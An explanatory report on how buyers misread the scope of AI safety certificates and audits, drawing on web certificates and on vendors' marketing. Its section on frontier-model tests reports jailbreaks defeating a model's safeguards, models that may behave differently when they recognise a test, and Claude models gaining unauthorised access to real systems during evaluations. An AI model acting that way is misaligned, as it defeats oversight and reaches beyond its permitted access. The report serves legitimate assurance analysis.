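# How Relying Parties Misread the Scope of AI Safety Certificates

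## Certificates, their scope and the people who rely on them

An AI safety certificate is an examiner's statement that an AI company, or one of its products, has met a set of written criteria. Companies obtain these certificates to reassure customers, insurers and regulators, most of whom cannot examine the AI themselves. The criteria are usually narrow. One certificate may cover how a company manages risk, and another the score of one model on one set of tests. Neither amounts to a finding that the AI is safe, but people who see the certificate may take it as one. People have made a very similar mistake with the certificates that secure connections to websites, and the record of it goes back decades.

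### Examiners, accreditors and relying parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) is an international standards glossary for testing, inspection and certification of every kind. It defines an attestation as the issue of a statement that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, a process, an organisation, a person or even a claim. A note to the definition adds that the assurance does not by itself create a contractual or other legal guarantee. A test score with no pass mark is not strictly an attestation, because the tester has measured something without judging it against a requirement. But readers can rely on a published AI evaluation in much the same way as on a certificate or an audit opinion, so it is convenient to use one word for all three.

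A company that vouches for its own product makes a declaration, whereas certification must come from a third party, a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in what is being certified. ISO/IEC still class an outside consultant's work as the company's own if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control.

In accreditation, an outside body attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out particular kinds of examination. Accreditation bodies also recognise one another's work across borders. A single organisation has managed those arrangements worldwide since January 2026, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a page from the American accreditation body ANAB.

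ISO/IEC 42001 describes an AI management system, the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation provides, develops or uses AI. Certifiers audit companies against this standard. A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), sets out what those certifiers must know and do, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess them. The accreditor has therefore examined the certifier, and the certifier has examined the company's processes, but neither has to have tested the company's chatbot. To put a mark of conformity on the chatbot itself, the company must use other standards, though its management-system certificate can serve as one input there.

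A relying party is anyone who acts on an attestation without having done the examination themselves. It may be a user, buyer, insurer or regulator, or software acting for one of them.

### The five parts of scope

ISO/IEC define the scope of an attestation as the range or characteristics of the objects it covers. For someone deciding whether to rely on a certificate, it helps to split scope into five parts: which property the examiner assessed, in which object, over which period, in what depth and under which conditions. Larkfield, an invented company that sells hospitals a chatbot to answer patients' questions, can illustrate all five.

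A certifier attests that Larkfield runs an AI management system, and a hospital misreads this as a finding about the company's chatbot. A good process makes a good product more likely, but the certifier attested only to the process and may never have used the chatbot.

A relying party can be right about which object was certified and still be wrong about which property was. Suppose a laboratory tests a hospital's chatbot itself and attests that it did not reveal patient records in response to a set of hostile prompts. The hospital then trusts the chatbot's medical advice more, although the laboratory did not check that advice.

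The period covered causes trouble because software changes. The laboratory runs its tests in March, Larkfield swaps in a new underlying model in June, and the badge is still on the website in December. Certification schemes partly address this through what ISO/IEC call surveillance, the systematic repetition of the examination to keep the statement valid. The issuer can also suspend or withdraw a statement that no longer holds. A one-off test report has no provision for surveillance, suspension or withdrawal unless somebody adds them.

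The depth of an audit is harder to see from outside. An auditor might read Larkfield's written procedure for handling incidents and interview two managers, or might compare the procedure with a year of incident records. The certificate can have the same wording in both cases. The hospital, knowing only that there was an audit, may assume the auditor checked the records when the auditor only read the procedure and interviewed the managers.

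Finally, conditions are the circumstances in which the finding holds. The laboratory tested the chatbot in English, through Larkfield's own app, with a content filter on. The hospital connects the chatbot to its own software without the filter and serves patients who write in Polish. Even if the test report is entirely accurate, the hospital can learn little from it about what those patients will read.

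Over-reading means taking an attestation to cover more than its scope. It can happen on any of the five parts, or on several at once. The object and property can usually fit on the face of a certificate, but the depth and conditions take paragraphs to describe, so they are more likely to be in a report that the buyer has to ask for.

### How a web certificate works

When a browser opens an "https" page, it has to establish that the machine it has reached belongs to the domain in the address, say example.com, and not to someone who has intercepted the traffic. It does this with a certificate, an electronic document that ties a domain name to a public key. The public key is mathematically paired with a private key, which the website keeps secret. An organisation called a certificate authority (CA) checks the applicant and signs the certificate. The signature is a code that only the holder of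 the CA's own private key could have produced, and that anyone can verify.

Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes how one CA issues certificates without human involvement. Software on the web server asks for a certificate for example.com. The CA responds with a challenge that only someone who controls the site should be able to complete, such as putting a file at a particular address on the site. The CA then checks for the file from several points on the network, because the connection must be unencrypted and an attacker might tamper with one of the routes. If the file is there, the server sends a signed request containing its public key. The CA verifies the request, issues the certificate, and submits it to Certificate Transparency logs, which are public, append-only records where outsiders can look for certificates that no CA should have issued.

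When a user visits a website, the browser checks the site's certificate using a root store, a list of the CAs that the browser or operating system trusts. A root programme is the team and the rules that decide which CAs are on that list, as Google explains in its introduction to Chrome's. A CA on the list often signs certificates for subordinate CAs, which in turn sign certificates for websites, so the browser follows the signatures upwards until it reaches a CA in its store. If it finds none, the user may see a warning or an error page. If it finds one and the domain and dates are right, the server proves that it holds the private key, the two sides agree on encryption keys, and nobody in between can then read or alter what passes. The user takes no part in these checks and sees at most a small icon by the address, which for many years was a padlock.

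This division of labour makes "relying party" a slightly awkward term on the web. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that CAs and browser makers have agreed on, define a relying party as a person or legal entity that relies on a valid certificate. The definition excludes a browser maker whose software merely displays certificate information, although in practice the software does nearly all of the checking for the user. The rules are not mandatory for CAs until browser makers adopt and enforce them.

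The same rulebook shows that an issuer can precisely define one part of scope, the period of validity. Since March 2026 a web certificate may last at most 200 days; the limit drops to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029. But a CA may issue a certificate based on a domain check that is already up to 200 days old, so on the certificate's last day that check can be about 400 days old. Under the 2029 limits, which allow a check to be reused for only 10 days, the maximum age falls to 57 days.

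### What the CA has checked

A certificate issued as just described is domain-validated, or DV. It is the basic kind, and most websites use it. The CA confirms that the applicant was the registrant of the domain name or had control of it, but only "as of the date the Certificate was issued", according to the CA/Browser Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements*.

A fraudster who registers a domain that looks like a bank's really does control that domain. The CA can verify this correctly and issue an accurate certificate, which gives victims an encrypted connection to the fraudster's site. Writing for Let's Encrypt in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, Aas (2015) explains that a DV certificate attests only that a public key belongs to a domain, and does not cover the site's content or who runs it. Aas adds that many people nonetheless think it should convey something about reputation,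 identity or safety.

Aas argued against trying to close the gap by making CAs examine more until certificates mean what people take them to mean. CAs do not see a site's content on an ongoing basis, and a page can turn malicious much faster than a CA can issue or revoke a certificate. An attacker rejected by one careful CA can also apply to another. Aas had a stake in the answer, as head of a CA about to begin issuing DV certificates automatically, but the argument about timing does not depend on who makes it. It also applies with some force to any AI product that its maker updates every few weeks. Let's Encrypt did check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites as a concession to public expectations, but dropped the check in January 2019.

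For extended validation (EV), the CA verifies which legal entity is behind the site, as well as control of the domain. The CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026) require enough detail to identify that entity, such as its name, place of business, jurisdiction and registration number. The verification can take days or weeks, and the site owner pays more for it. The guidelines state that an EV certificate concerns only the identity of its holder and gives no assurance that the holder obeys the law, deals honestly or is safe to do business with.

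The CA/Browser Forum's *EV FAQ* illustrates this with a firm called Bob's Websites. A visitor to a site with that name in its EV certificate can be sure that Bob's Websites controls it, but cannot tell whether Bob is offering something useful or running a swindle. If the CA learns of a swindle it will revoke the certificate, but it cannot know in advance. Some of the Forum's own wording, however, could encourage customers to think that EV means "safe". The same FAQ tells site owners that an EV certificate indicates to customers that the owners are "very interested in ensuring their safety and privacy", and the guidelines say that one of EV's secondary purposes is to help establish the legitimacy of a business.

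### Three different errors

Over-reading is only one of the ways in which reliance on a certificate goes wrong, and the others call for different remedies.

Over-reading occurs when a certificate is accurate but the relying party infers more from it than it certifies. The browser padlock is the standard example. It indicates a secure connection, but *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark) found that 89% of 1,880 American Chrome users surveyed had some misconception about its meaning.

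Failing to notice a certificate is nearly the opposite of believing that it means "safe". The certificate is accurate and relevant, but the person it should inform learns nothing from it. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) removed the EV display from a sample of Chrome users' browsers and found most measures of their behaviour unchanged. The two errors are hard to design against together, because a larger and more reassuring badge might cure inattention while spreading the belief that the badge means "safe".

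Relying parties can also be misled by trusting a certificate whose issuer has failed. If a CA wrongly gives a certificate for example.com to a stranger, that certificate looks like any other, and a user who understands its scope will still be deceived. Similarly, a hospital could read Larkfield's management-system certificate correctly without knowing that the certifier sold it without an audit. Better wording on the certificate would not help the user or the hospital. An honest issuer can withdraw certificates it issued by mistake, but if the issuer is the problem, someone else has to act. On the web, the root programme does this. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8*, if a CA breaks the rules, Chrome may accept its certificates only within limits, or Google may remove it from the root store. Withdrawing trust in this way is called distrust.

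### Why compare AI certificates with web certificates

Web certificates date from the 1990s. Aas recalls that people then thought of them as special protection for banks and shops. They have since spread to most of the web, so both the certificates and the public's interpretation of them have had time to stabilize. The common rules have applied since July 2012, and every amendment is dated.

The web also allows measurements that are hard to make elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues worked at Google, so they could change the display for 1% of the users of Chrome's main release and compare them with another 1% during ordinary browsing, with millions of browsers in each group. Researchers have no comparable way to vary a badge on an AI vendor's page. When browser makers have lost confidence in a CA, they have published their decisions to withdraw trust, which outsiders can study.

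The comparison with web certificates has limits. A machine can test whether someone controls a domain, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI product is "safe", so the web's methods of checking will not transfer unchanged. The evidence about how people read web certificates may transfer better. The padlock's simple claim should be easier to read correctly than a certificate about how an organisation manages AI, so people who misread the first may also misread the second. However, the reader of an AI certificate is often a professional buyer who has weeks to decide and the standing to ask for the full report, and who may not make the same mistakes as someone glancing at an address bar.

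## What AI attestations examine

A hospital that asks an AI company for evidence of good practice will often get several documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four credentials for its commercial products: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI management, an ISO 27001 certificate for information security, SOC 2 reports, and a configuration ready for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. These credentials mostly concern how Anthropic runs its business and protects data, though a hospital could easily misread them as four checks on Claude. The hospital would need other evidence about how Claude answers patients.

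### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first decides what the auditor will examine by writing a scope statement, which sets the boundaries of its AI management system. The scope can cover the whole business or only some of its products and offices. If Larkfield also sold a tool that helps hospitals rank job applicants, it could leave that tool out of the scope and its certificate would still be accurate.

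Schellman's *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), a guide from an American certifier, covers the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, which start with context, leadership, planning and support. The company has to assess the risks of its AI, consider how the AI might affect people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. But the company sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The standard sets no maximum error rate for a medical chatbot, for example, so an auditor cannot refuse Larkfield a certificate for exceeding one.

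An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, which include testing an AI system before release, recording where data came from and planning how to tell users about incidents. The company sets out which controls it needs in a statement of applicability and justifies leaving out the rest. Two companies with identical certificates may therefore have different controls in place. A buyer who wants to know which controls a company has must ask for the statement, because the certificate doesn't include it.

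Certifiers audit in two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents and judges whether the company is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to find out whether the company follows its own procedures and whether those procedures work. The company must correct any major failing before it can receive a certificate. For a minor failing, the certifier only has to accept a plan to fix it, so a company can receive its certificate while it still has known faults.

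The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which is shorter than the original audit and covers only part of the system. It does a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. If Larkfield replaces its underlying model in June, the certifier may not find out until the following spring, and even then may check only that Larkfield followed its procedure for making changes.

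Accreditors are one step further from the AI because they review the certifiers. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) to review certifiers that audit AI management systems. Among other things, a certifier must have an enforceable contract that covers all of a client's sites within the scope, and must remain responsible for its own decisions.

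Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the services listed on it. Schellman issued the certificate under accreditation from ANAB. When AWS announced the certificate in November 2024, it named four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The certificate did not cover the other AI services AWS sold at the time.

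A hospital that builds its own chatbot on Bedrock is a customer of a certified company, but the chatbot itself is not certified. AWS's certificate covers how the company manages Bedrock, but not how other developers trained the models available there. AWS describes the certificate fairly carefully, as an independent finding that the company is "taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities", not a finding about the results of those steps.

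Buyers can look up some of this themselves. Anthropic provides its certificate through an online Trust Center, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists the company in its public registry (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*).

### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on the controls around a company's information system. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and licensed independent accountants apply them, as Umesh explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026). Every report covers security. The company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity", meaning whether the system processes data completely and accurately.

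The company's managers describe the system and state that its controls meet the criteria. The accountant examines the description and the controls. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company designs its own controls. The criteria don't prescribe a particular lock, for example, so the accountant judges whether the locks Larkfield uses are good enough to meet them.

There are two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly between three months and a year. Suppose Larkfield requires that employees lose access to patient conversations within a day of leaving. For a Type 1 report, the accountant would confirm that a sensible procedure existed. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would also take a sample of people who left during the period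 and compare their leaving dates with the dates Larkfield closed their accounts.

A Type 2 report also lists the accountant's tests and their results, including any failures. For a buyer who reads past the opinion, this solves much of the problem of hidden depth described earlier. The opinion can be favourable even when some tests failed, because the accountant may judge the failures too minor to change it.

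Some of the omissions are easy to miss. If Larkfield rents its computers from a cloud provider and its model from an AI developer, it may exclude those suppliers' controls from the report. The opinion may also depend on the customer doing certain things, such as closing the accounts of hospital staff who leave. The period the report covers has already ended when the buyer receives it, and the accountant gives no opinion on what has happened since.

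The biggest omission for AI is usually the model's behaviour. An accountant may confirm that only three authorised engineers can change the chatbot's instructions, yet never check whether those instructions produce good medical advice. Processing integrity comes closer to covering the chatbot's answers, but it is optional, and the accountant would still examine Larkfield's controls over accuracy rather than grade a large set of replies.

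The AICPA is revising the criteria and taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). In November the AICPA also proposed changes to how companies describe the system under examination, according to the same publication's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). The description determines what the opinion covers, so buyers comparing two reports over the next few years will need to check which version of the criteria each accountant used.

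### AIUC-1 and the joint offering with the AICPA

AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a firm that offers certification, auditing and insurance for agents. The standard's six principles are security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

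AIUC's certification, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, includes adversarial testing of the product. Schellman, which works with AIUC, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests of the agent every quarter. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the detailed report. For a hospital worried that a chatbot might reveal patient records, this testing is much more relevant than a certificate about management.

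The scope is still narrower than "this company's AI agents are safe". AIUC-1 has no definition of an agent, so the vendor decides which of its products to put forward, and with which tools and data. A version of Larkfield's chatbot that can only look up appointments might pass, and the hospital might then give the chatbot permission to cancel them. Scenarios based on past incidents are better at finding similar failures than new kinds. A model that Larkfield installs the day after a quarterly test can run for almost three months before the next one, although that is much shorter than the year between ISO surveillance visits.

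AIUC also has more roles than any single organisation in the ISO system. It wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates. Its insurance business could make it more careful, if it bears some of the losses when an agent it has certified goes wrong. But it also earns money when it certifies more companies, and a buyer cannot tell from a certificate which incentive is stronger.

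In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide for accountants choosing AI tools.

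The combination makes sense because accountants examine the controls around the system and AIUC tests how the agent behaves, which each mostly leaves to the other. But the two halves can cover different periods. If the accountants' part is a Type 2 report, it covers past months, whereas each quarterly test covers the agent as it was that day. "Comprehensive" also refers to business risk, and a hospital's patients may face risks that cost the vendor very little.

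### CE marking under the EU AI Act

The CE mark on a toy or a kettle is the manufacturer's own claim that the product meets EU law. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the mark to high-risk AI systems. To use it, the provider must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In many cases no outsider checks that the provider has met them before the system goes on sale.

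The assessor depends on the system's intended use. For nearly all the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, the provider assesses itself. It checks its own quality-management system, technical documents and development process against the requirements, then signs a declaration. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this is a declaration and not a certification, however thorough the assessment is.

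Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception on the list. The provider can assess them itself only if it has fully applied technical standards or specifications that the EU has recognised for the purpose. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. The notified body examines the quality-management system and the technical documents. It can ask for the training and test data, and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

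AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, follows the existing procedure for those products, with the AI requirements added. Larkfield could assess its applicant-ranking tool itself, because recruitment is on the list. If it sold its chatbot for diagnosing patients, medical-device law would usually require a notified body to assess it. If the chatbot only gave out visiting hours, it would probably not be high-risk and would need no CE mark under the Act.

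If a notified body took part in the conformity assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE" in the mark. A buyer who sees the letters alone should assume that the provider did the assessment itself.

Notified bodies issue certificates for up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for regulated products. A provider has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial, so a system that keeps learning can change a good deal under the same mark. Providers of the general-purpose models underneath many AI products have separate obligations under the Act, and those models do not carry a CE mark. A mark on Larkfield's product would not mean that anyone had approved the model inside it for other uses.

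As adopted, the Act applied these rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A buyer should check which date applies to a product before treating a missing mark as a breach of the law.

### Government tests of frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some of the most capable AI models, often before release and by agreement with the developer. They focus mainly on abilities that could cause large-scale harm, so their results may have little bearing on whether a chatbot gives good advice about a rash.

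For example, a joint report from November 2024 describes how the two institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They measured its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and compared it with earlier models. They also tried publicly known methods of getting round its safeguards, which worked in most cases. The institutes called their findings preliminary. They had limited time and resources, and with more of either they might have reached different conclusions. In a description of its approach, also from 2024, the UK institute stated that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to declare any system safe.

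If a model fails to break into a test network, the result shows only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time it was given. A determined attacker might get better results from it. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The meaning of a result also depends on whether the safeguards were on. Cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards in released models, as Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This is reasonable if the tester wants to know what the underlying model can do, but a reader who misses that condition may think any customer could get the same help with hacking. If the safeguards were on, a reader could make the opposite mistake and assume the model lacks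 an ability it is only refusing to use.

Testers can be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. In four of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious. The UK institute has separately reported an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

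### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies also publish their own safety assessments, and some invite outsiders to criticise them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three ways its models might contribute to a catastrophe: by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment), by automating research and development, and by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

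That was higher than its earlier rating of "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic added that its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

The argument has eight main claims. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they would not be good at doing harm unnoticed. It then claims that the misalignment it already knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Two of the other five claims concern whether monitoring and other safeguards would limit the damage from a misaligned model. In the worst case, where misalignment is severe and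 unnoticed, Anthropic considers itself only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Four arguments support the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave. Anthropic treats each argument as showing only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are reasonably independent, but combining them would add much less if the same blind spot affected all four.

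Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

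The reason for their agreement affects what readers can conclude about later models. If a model is low-risk because its developer has trained and monitored it well, the next model may be low-risk too, as long as the developer keeps up that work. If it is low-risk because it cannot yet cause a catastrophe, the finding weakens with each more capable model. If the methods might return "low" even when the risk is higher, a second "low" next year would not be very reassuring.

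The review itself had a limited scope. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They assessed Anthropic's case rather than building their own. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made some minor edits in response to Anthropic's comments and did not change their conclusions.

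The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have known this.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, covers the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". This is a fair summary for ten words, and it includes both the criticism and the agreement. But it omits the reason METR agreed, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic's safeguards had passed. An even shorter version, "METR agrees that the risk is low", would also be true but would omit the criticism too.

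The same few words would fit two other METR reviews with rather different findings. In May, METR (2026) published its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed that this risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a key field.

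METR reviewed the subject again in November with much better access, including a private version of the August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that existed on 15 July. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk. The summary "METR agrees that the risk is low" is also accurate here, but it omits the possibility that the threshold had been crossed.

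### The attestations compared by scope

The table describes a typical example of each kind. The details of a particular certificate or report may differ.

| Attestation and examiner | Property | Object | Period | Depth | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, from a certifier | Whether the company runs an AI management system that meets the standard | The activities, products and sites in the scope statement | Three years, with surveillance at least once a year | Documents, interviews and samples of records; no required test of the model by the auditor | The company's own risk criteria and choice of controls |
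| SOC 2 report, from a licensed accountant | Controls for security, plus any other categories the company chooses | The system that the company describes | One date for Type 1; a past period, often 3 to 12 months, for Type 2 | Design of controls for Type 1; tests of whether they worked as well for Type 2 | May exclude suppliers and assume that customers operate certain controls |
| AIUC-1 certificate, from AIUC with an outside auditor | Six principles, including security, safety and reliability | The agent that the vendor puts forward | Tests every quarter | Thousands of adversarial scenarios, plus audit evidence | The tools, data and setting used in the tests |
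| CE mark after self-assessment by the provider | Whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI | One high-risk system | Until a substantial modification | The provider's review of its own processes and documents | The purpose that the provider intends |
| CE mark after assessment by a notified body | The same requirements, plus product law where it applies | One high-risk system or the product containing it | Certificate of up to four or five years, or until a substantial modification | Outside review of processes and documents, with tests if needed | The purpose that the provider intends |
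| Government test, by the UK institute or CAISI | Selected dangerous capabilities, and sometimes safeguards | One version of a model | A limited time, often before release | Direct testing with limited time and resources | The testers' tools, instructions and access, with safeguards on or off |
| METR's October 2026 review | Whether Anthropic's case about misalignment risk holds up | One section of Anthropic's internal risk report | Risk as of July 2026 | A relatively lightweight review of the written case | No access beyond the internal report; Anthropic could veto or redact |

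## How a narrow finding becomes a broad claim in marketing

A company that has paid for an audit usually wants its customers to know. The auditor's report is long and normally confidential, so the company shares shorter versions: a certificate, then a press release, a badge on its website, and finally a one-word answer on a buyer's questionnaire. Each version can be accurate, or nearly so, and still omit something the buyer needs.

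### From audit report to questionnaire

Suppose Larkfield passes an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The auditor's report lists the records sampled and the minor failings Larkfield has promised to fix, but the certificate need not mention either. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, sets out what a certificate must contain. According to the text in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), this includes the names of the company and certifier, the standard, the dates, and the activities, products and services in scope. For AI certificates, ISO/IEC 42006 adds the version number of the statement of applicability, but not the list of controls in it. The depth of the audit is therefore the first part of its scope to be left out, along with most of the conditions.

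The certificate itself can still state its limits clearly. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), which the American certifier issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, gives an expiry date in October 2028. It also states that it does not imply certification of any product, process or service, even one within the scope, so a buyer who reads that far should not mistake it for a product certification.

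Marketers are likely to drop the certificate's validity period next. Larkfield's press release announces that the company "has achieved" certification but gives no expiry date, and it stays online after the certificate lapses. The release can also misstate what was certified. A writer who finds "Larkfield's AI management system" too dull for a headline may replace it with "Larkfield's chatbot", which turns a finding about an organisation into one about a product.

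A badge has room for little more than the name of the standard and the certifier. Auditdata's *Certificate*, for example, covers a Danish company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes. A company that trains its own models could be certified to the same standard with a very different scope and display much the same badge.

Badges can also persuade people when no attestation backs them. Hunt's *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong* cites tests by the Baymard Institute of how secure different website seals made shoppers feel. A seal the researchers invented did significantly better than the seals of established certificate vendors, except Norton's.

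Finally, a hospital asks Larkfield in a questionnaire, "Is your AI certified to ISO/IEC 42001?" The salesperson ticks "yes". Ticking "no" would also mislead the hospital, since Larkfield does hold a certificate. The hospital contributed to the problem by asking about "your AI" and leaving no room for a scope statement.

The hospital may have to work to get the scope statement. In *You have completed ISO/IEC 42001 certification*, a publicity kit for newly certified companies, the certifier A-LIGN suggests sharing the certificate on formal request and highly recommends a non-disclosure agreement. The public then sees the badge without the scope. But the hospital can ask the certifier directly, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to disclose a client's scope to anyone who asks, apart from exceptional cases such as security.

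### How MasterControl's wording changed

MasterControl, which sells quality-management software to drug makers and other life-science companies, announced on 15 July 2025 that its AI management system had achieved ISO/IEC 42001 certification. That statement correctly identified what was certified. But in the same release, its chief product officer, Sue Marchant, told customers that the certification assured them the company's tools had "the highest standards of security, compliance, and ethical considerations in mind". An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor cannot establish that, because each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

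MasterControl told customers on its blog that the AI tools it had already released "were confirmed to already comply with this standard". The standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for organisations, so a tool that summarises documents cannot itself comply with it. The auditor may have found that MasterControl developed the tools under processes that met the standard, which would be a useful but different finding.

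On a product page, MasterControl tells buyers that the certification means they can trust its AI "to be aligned with your regulatory compliance requirements". The certifier assessed something different, whether MasterControl met a general AI standard, and could do so without knowing what any particular drug maker's regulators require.

In January 2026, MasterControl launched SOP Analyzer, a tool that compares a manufacturer's standard operating procedures with regulations and suggests corrections (MasterControl, 2026). The company's chief technology officer, Alex Kaplunov, described the underlying platform as "developed in alignment with ISO 42001 standards". The phrase literally describes how MasterControl built the platform, and a company with no certificate could use it if it had tried to follow the standard. But a buyer who knows that MasterControl is certified may well conclude that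 an auditor approved the platform, and perhaps SOP Analyzer too. MasterControl released the tool six months after announcing its certificate, so the original auditor cannot have examined the finished version.

Aguardic's *ISO 42001 in the Wild* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI compliance software, warns buyers that the same phrase, "in alignment with", does not mean "certified". It adds that a product built on the platform may or may not fall inside the audited scope, which only the scope statement can settle.

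Twelve weeks later, the wording was stronger. MasterControl (2026) said that its new Event Summarizer, which condenses records of quality problems, ran on an "ISO 42001-certified AI platform". The wording may have an innocent explanation, such as a scope statement that names the platform, but even then the certificate would cover only how MasterControl manages the platform.

At least one outside analyst has also repeated the claim. MasterControl's summary of an analyst's report on the company lists among its strengths that its AI platform "is certified to ISO 42001 standards". A buyer who reads the claim there could take it for independent confirmation, although the analyst may have got it from MasterControl.

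### Other companies' announcements

ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organization's AI management system, but Jitterbit (2025), which sells software for connecting business systems, announced in the first sentence of its press release that its "AI-infused Harmony platform" had achieved the certification. The release also displayed A-LIGN's badge. In its online documentation, Jitterbit attributes the certificate to its information security management system, which is a different system with its own standard, ISO 27001.

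In a white paper on Harmony's security, Jitterbit again lists ISO 42001 among the standards for which the platform "has also been certified". The list mixes voluntary standards with laws such as HIPAA, so a buyer cannot tell from it who examined what. An employee who uses this white paper to answer buyers' questionnaires will repeat the error in good faith.

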